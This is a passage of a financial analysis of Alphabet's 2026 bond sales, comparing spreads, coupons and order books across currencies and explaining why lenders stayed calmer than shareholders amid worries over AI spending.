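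No price for the 2126 notes seems to have been published after July. They may well have fallen further, because yields on Alphabet's dollar bonds kept rising. *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) gives a price of about 95.43 on 2 November for the 4.1% dollar notes due in 2031. That is a yield of about 5.3%, up from the 4.875% Alphabet paid on new five-year notes in August. If the yield on the 2126 notes had risen by another quarter of a point after July, they would be worth about £87.

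### What Alphabet paid to borrow again

Prices of new bonds are better evidence than quotes for the 2126 notes, because lenders actually pay the new-bond prices, while the notes rarely trade. The table lists the two largest February sales, followed by Alphabet's later ones. Each spread is for a single tranche, in basis points over a government bond unless otherwise noted.

| Sale | Amount | Orders | Orders ÷ amount | Reported spread |
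|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, US dollars | $20 billion | $103 billion (peak) | 5.2 | 95 (40-year) |
| February, sterling | £5.5 billion | about £30 billion | 5.5 | 120 (100-year) |
| May, euros | €9 billion | over €18.3 billion (final) | 2.0 | wider than in November 2025 |
| May, Canadian dollars | C$8.5 billion | over C$20 billion | 2.4 | 115 (30-year, first guidance) |
| May, yen | ¥576.5 billion | not reported | – | about 52 (10-year) |
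| August, US dollars | $25 billion | about $115 billion (peak) | 4.6 | 130 (40-year) |
| August, Australian dollars | A$5.5 billion | about A$18 billion | 3.3 | 180 over its benchmark (20-year) |
| November, euros | €6 billion | over €17 billion | 2.8 | not reported |
| November, Hong Kong dollars | HK$16 billion | over HK$32.5 billion | 2.0 | 25–30 below first guidance |
| November, Singapore dollars | S$2.28 billion | over S$4 billion | 1.8 | 20–25 below first guidance |

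Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) wrongly gives the total for the Canadian sale as C$9.5 billion. The four tranches it lists add up to C$8.5 billion, which is also the figure in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026).

Most of the apparent drop in demand after February, from more than five times the amount on offer to about twice, comes from comparing different markets and different moments in a sale. For instance, the dollar figures are peaks, while the May euro figure is what remained at the end.

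Total bids for a bond depend on when in the sale they are counted, as Alphabet's May euro sale shows. Early that day, its banks were offering about 40 basis points more than its existing euro bonds yielded, and bids passed €25.2 billion, according to the Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. By the end, the extra yield had fallen to 8.8 basis points and bids to about €18.3 billion, The Star's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for AI deal* (2026) reported. The cut of about 30 basis points led investors to withdraw more than a quarter of the bids.

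Bankers call the extra yield a borrower offers over its existing bonds a new-issue concession. In Alphabet's previous euro sale, in November 2025, the concession was 7.8 basis points. The increase to 8.8 is trivial, adding less than €1 million a year in interest on €9 billion. The widening of spreads since November for the same maturities was more meaningful.

In November 2026 Alphabet returned to the euro market and again paid more to borrow. 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)首次发行港元及新加坡元债券 筹资近40亿美元拓宽AI融资渠道* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says the cost was clearly higher than in May and links this to growing worries about the size of AI investment and the returns on it. Higher government bond yields may explain part of the increase.

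The Hong Kong and Singapore sales are weaker evidence of demand. AsiaOne reported that early orders for the Hong Kong dollar notes exceeded HK$24 billion, but HK$12.78 billion of that came from the banks running the sale. In Singapore the banks' share was about a third. Demand was still strong enough for Alphabet to double the Hong Kong sale from the HK$8 billion minimum it had considered. Alphabet also paid less than the 5.50% yield first offered on the ten-year Hong Kong notes. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026) gives a final yield of 5.20%.

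In Australia, the law firm Allens (2026) called the A$18 billion order book the largest ever for a corporate bond. Alphabet did not get the money cheaply, though. It paid a modest concession compared with its dollar bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Alphabet floods Kangaroo market with record A$5.5bn debut*. ("Kangaroo" is the trade's name for a foreign borrower's bond in Australian dollars.)

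### Dollars in February and August

The two dollar sales are the most comparable because they were in the same market, six months apart, and shared seven maturities. The table compares the coupons at all of these maturities except 40 years. The August coupons come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

| Approximate term | Coupon in February | Coupon in August | Increase |
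|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.700% | 4.625% | 0.925 points |
| 5 years | 4.100% | 4.875% | 0.775 points |
| 7 years | 4.400% | 5.200% | 0.800 points |
| 10 years | 4.800% | 5.450% | 0.650 points |
| 20 years | 5.500% | 6.250% | 0.750 points |
| 30 years | 5.650% | 6.375% | 0.725 points |

The August notes in this table total $20 billion, and Alphabet pays about $150 million more in interest on them each year than it would have at February's coupons.

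As with the 2126 notes, much of the increase in the 30-year coupon is unrelated to Alphabet. Webull reported that in August the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007. But the spread on Alphabet's 40-year notes also rose, from 95 basis points in February to 130 in August. If the 30-year spread rose by the same 35 basis points, that accounts for nearly half of the increase in the coupon.

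Dina reports that Alphabet's banks started the 40-year notes at a spread of 155 basis points in August and ended at 130. In February they had started at 120 and ended at 95. Lenders therefore got 35 basis points more in August, even though strong orders let the banks cut the spread by 25 basis points in both sales. Comparing only the orders and the cuts would miss that increase.

### Weaker credit or too many bonds?

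Alphabet's spreads could have widened because lenders thought the company more likely to default, or because they already owned a lot of its bonds. In February some strategists warned that the amount of borrowing could push spreads wider even without a credit crunch, TechRepublic reported.

Ian Horn, a portfolio manager at the bond investor Muzinich, told Bloomberg in May, in the article on Advisor Perspectives, that investors were earning extra yield because of worries about how the market would absorb so many bonds, and not necessarily because of doubts about the companies' ability to repay. He saw it as a chance to earn more without lending to riskier companies.

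Hyperscalers sold about $194 billion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, nearly 80% more than a year earlier, according to Dina. Alphabet had sold more than $114 billion of debt since the start of 2025, the most of any AI-related borrower, and its dealers told investors in August that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. Lenders who expect another large sale in six months have less reason to accept a narrow spread today.

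Michael Teig, a credit strategist at UniCredit, saw a problem beyond supply. In a 23 July note quoted by 钛媒体, he argued that wider hyperscaler spreads had reopened the debate about whether the companies' business models were viable with such high capital spending.

Alphabet's credit ratings support Horn's view. AsiaOne reported that the November notes were expected to have the same Aa2 and AA+ ratings as those sold in February. Agencies are often slow to change a rating, but the unchanged ratings are still some evidence because agencies were taking AI spending into account. TechCentral, the Irish site that published Kitson's article, reported in early November that S&P had cut the outlook on Meta's rating to negative because of its high AI spending.

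The order of events also suggests that Alphabet's own finances were not the main cause at first. The Star reported that Meta sold $25 billion of bonds on 30 April, paying wider spreads on nearly all of them than it had in October, and that orders peaked at a lower level. Alphabet's euro spreads were also wider the following week, but it did not report negative free cash flow until late July. Lenders may have expected that, since Alphabet had just raised its spending plan, but two companies with different businesses had to pay more within a few days of each other.

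July was worse for the whole group. Alphabet's new spending plan helped to set off a fall in technology bonds, the spread on a SpaceX bond widened, and a bond sale for a Meta data centre attracted little enthusiasm, according to Dina. Two or three weeks later, Alphabet's $25 billion sale drew one of the year's largest order books. Lenders would not have returned so quickly for an extra 35 basis points if they had lost faith in the company. They may well have wanted the higher return simply because they had plenty of AI bonds to choose from.

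Cheap money and enthusiasm explain this pattern better than trust alone. Spreads were low for everyone in February, and they later widened for several AI borrowers together, including one whose ratings had not changed. Lenders had not necessarily been reckless, since a 40-year spread of 130 basis points is still what a very strong company pays.

Mechanical demand for long sterling bonds seems to have helped the 2126 notes a little. Their spread widened by at most 20 basis points by July, if the benchmark was the 2073 gilt, while the 40-year dollar spread was 35 basis points wider by August. Alphabet also sold no more sterling bonds in those months, so sterling buyers had less new supply to absorb than buyers of dollar bonds. However, the August figure is for a new bond and includes a concession, and the 2073 gilt's own price movements can hide changes in the spread.

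Alphabet also set records for a corporate or foreign borrower in Canadian dollars, yen and Australian dollars, which suggests that demand was not only a peculiarity of sterling. Investors in those markets had a different mechanical reason to buy: they owned few bonds of this kind. Fukase reported in *Alphabet sells biggest yen bond on record by foreign issuer* that Taketoshi Tsuchiya of Fujiwara Capital contrasted tired American investors with Japanese ones who were still hungry for yield. Alphabet paid 3.189% on its ten-year yen notes, while the Japanese government paid 2.67%. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, similarly told 金融界's source that Asian investors can rarely lend to such a highly rated technology company in their own currencies.

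That kind of demand helps Alphabet only until investors in each new market hold as much of its debt as they want. After that, Alphabet will have to offer them a higher yield too, as it already does in dollars and euros.

### Why did the shares fall so much further?

Alphabet's shares fell almost 19% in October. On Thursday 29 October, the day after its third-quarter results, they lost about $500 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in the company's history, according to Kitson. That is nearly four times what Alphabet owed its bondholders at the end of September. The following Monday, Alphabet opened its euro sale, and lenders offered more than €17 billion. Its dollar notes due in 2031 hardly moved that day.

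Lenders and shareholders had the same information but stood to lose different things. Suppose a company has $100 million in cash and owes lenders $60 million in a year. It can spend $80 million on a project that is equally likely to return $200 million or nothing.

| | Lenders receive | Shareholders keep |
|---|---|---|
| No project | $60 million | $40 million |
| Project succeeds | $60 million | $160 million |
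| Project fails | $20 million | nothing |
| Average with the project | $40 million | $80 million |

The project is worth doing because it turns $100 million into an average of $120 million. Shareholders should like it, since their average doubles. Lenders should dislike it because they gain nothing if it succeeds and lose the money that would have repaid them if it fails. To break even on average, lenders would need to be promised $100 million instead of $60 million.

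A bondholder can also profit from Alphabet's success by selling at a higher price, but unlike a shareholder's profit, this gain is limited. If gilt yields had stayed where they were in February and Alphabet's spread had disappeared, the 2126 notes would have been worth about £125. Alphabet could then have redeemed them for about £119.75, so growing trust in the company could have earned a buyer at most about 20%.

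Alphabet is far less fragile than the company in the example, which explains why lenders were so calm in October. The news that upset shareholders was mostly about growth. *GOOGL Stock Drops 10% Overnight* (Wraight, 2026) reports that search advertising brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, when analysts had expected $64.9 billion, although total revenue grew by 25% and Google Cloud's doubled. A share price depends on profits many years ahead, so a hint that AI might weaken Google's search business can cut Alphabet's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars. For lenders, a $1.5 billion shortfall matters very little when the company takes in $127.6 billion in three months.

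Lenders have more reason to watch Alphabet's cash. Its free cash flow fell from about $10 billion in the first quarter to −$5.9 billion in the second and −$9.1 billion in the third, based on figures in EconoTimes and the nine-month total. Dina notes that the second quarter was the first with negative free cash flow since Alphabet's stock-market debut in 2004. According to Kitson, Microsoft was the only major technology company still generating cash in the third quarter.

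Much of the increase in Alphabet's reserves between December and June was borrowed or hard to use. At the end of 2025, cash and securities exceeded bond debt by $78 billion. By the end of June, the difference was about $61 billion, excluding the SpaceX shares that Alphabet could not yet sell, even though the company had raised $49.5 billion from shareholders that month. The SpaceX shares are an unreliable substitute for cash because they tend to lose value when investors turn against technology. Wraight reports that Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter, mostly because of SpaceX.

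Holders of the 100-year bond, due in 2126, have the most at stake in these reserves. Holders of Alphabet's three-year notes need the money to last only until 2029, and $61 billion makes that close to certain. Holders of the 100-year bond depend on what Alphabet's data centres earn after today's reserves are gone, but they get no share of the profit if those earnings are very large.

The share price also matters to lenders, because selling new shares is the only way for Alphabet to raise money from investors who would take losses before lenders do. At October's lower price, it has to sell almost a quarter more shares to raise the same amount. If shareholders became unwilling to fund AI spending, Alphabet would have to cut that spending, use up its reserves or borrow still more, and only cutting the spending would benefit existing lenders.
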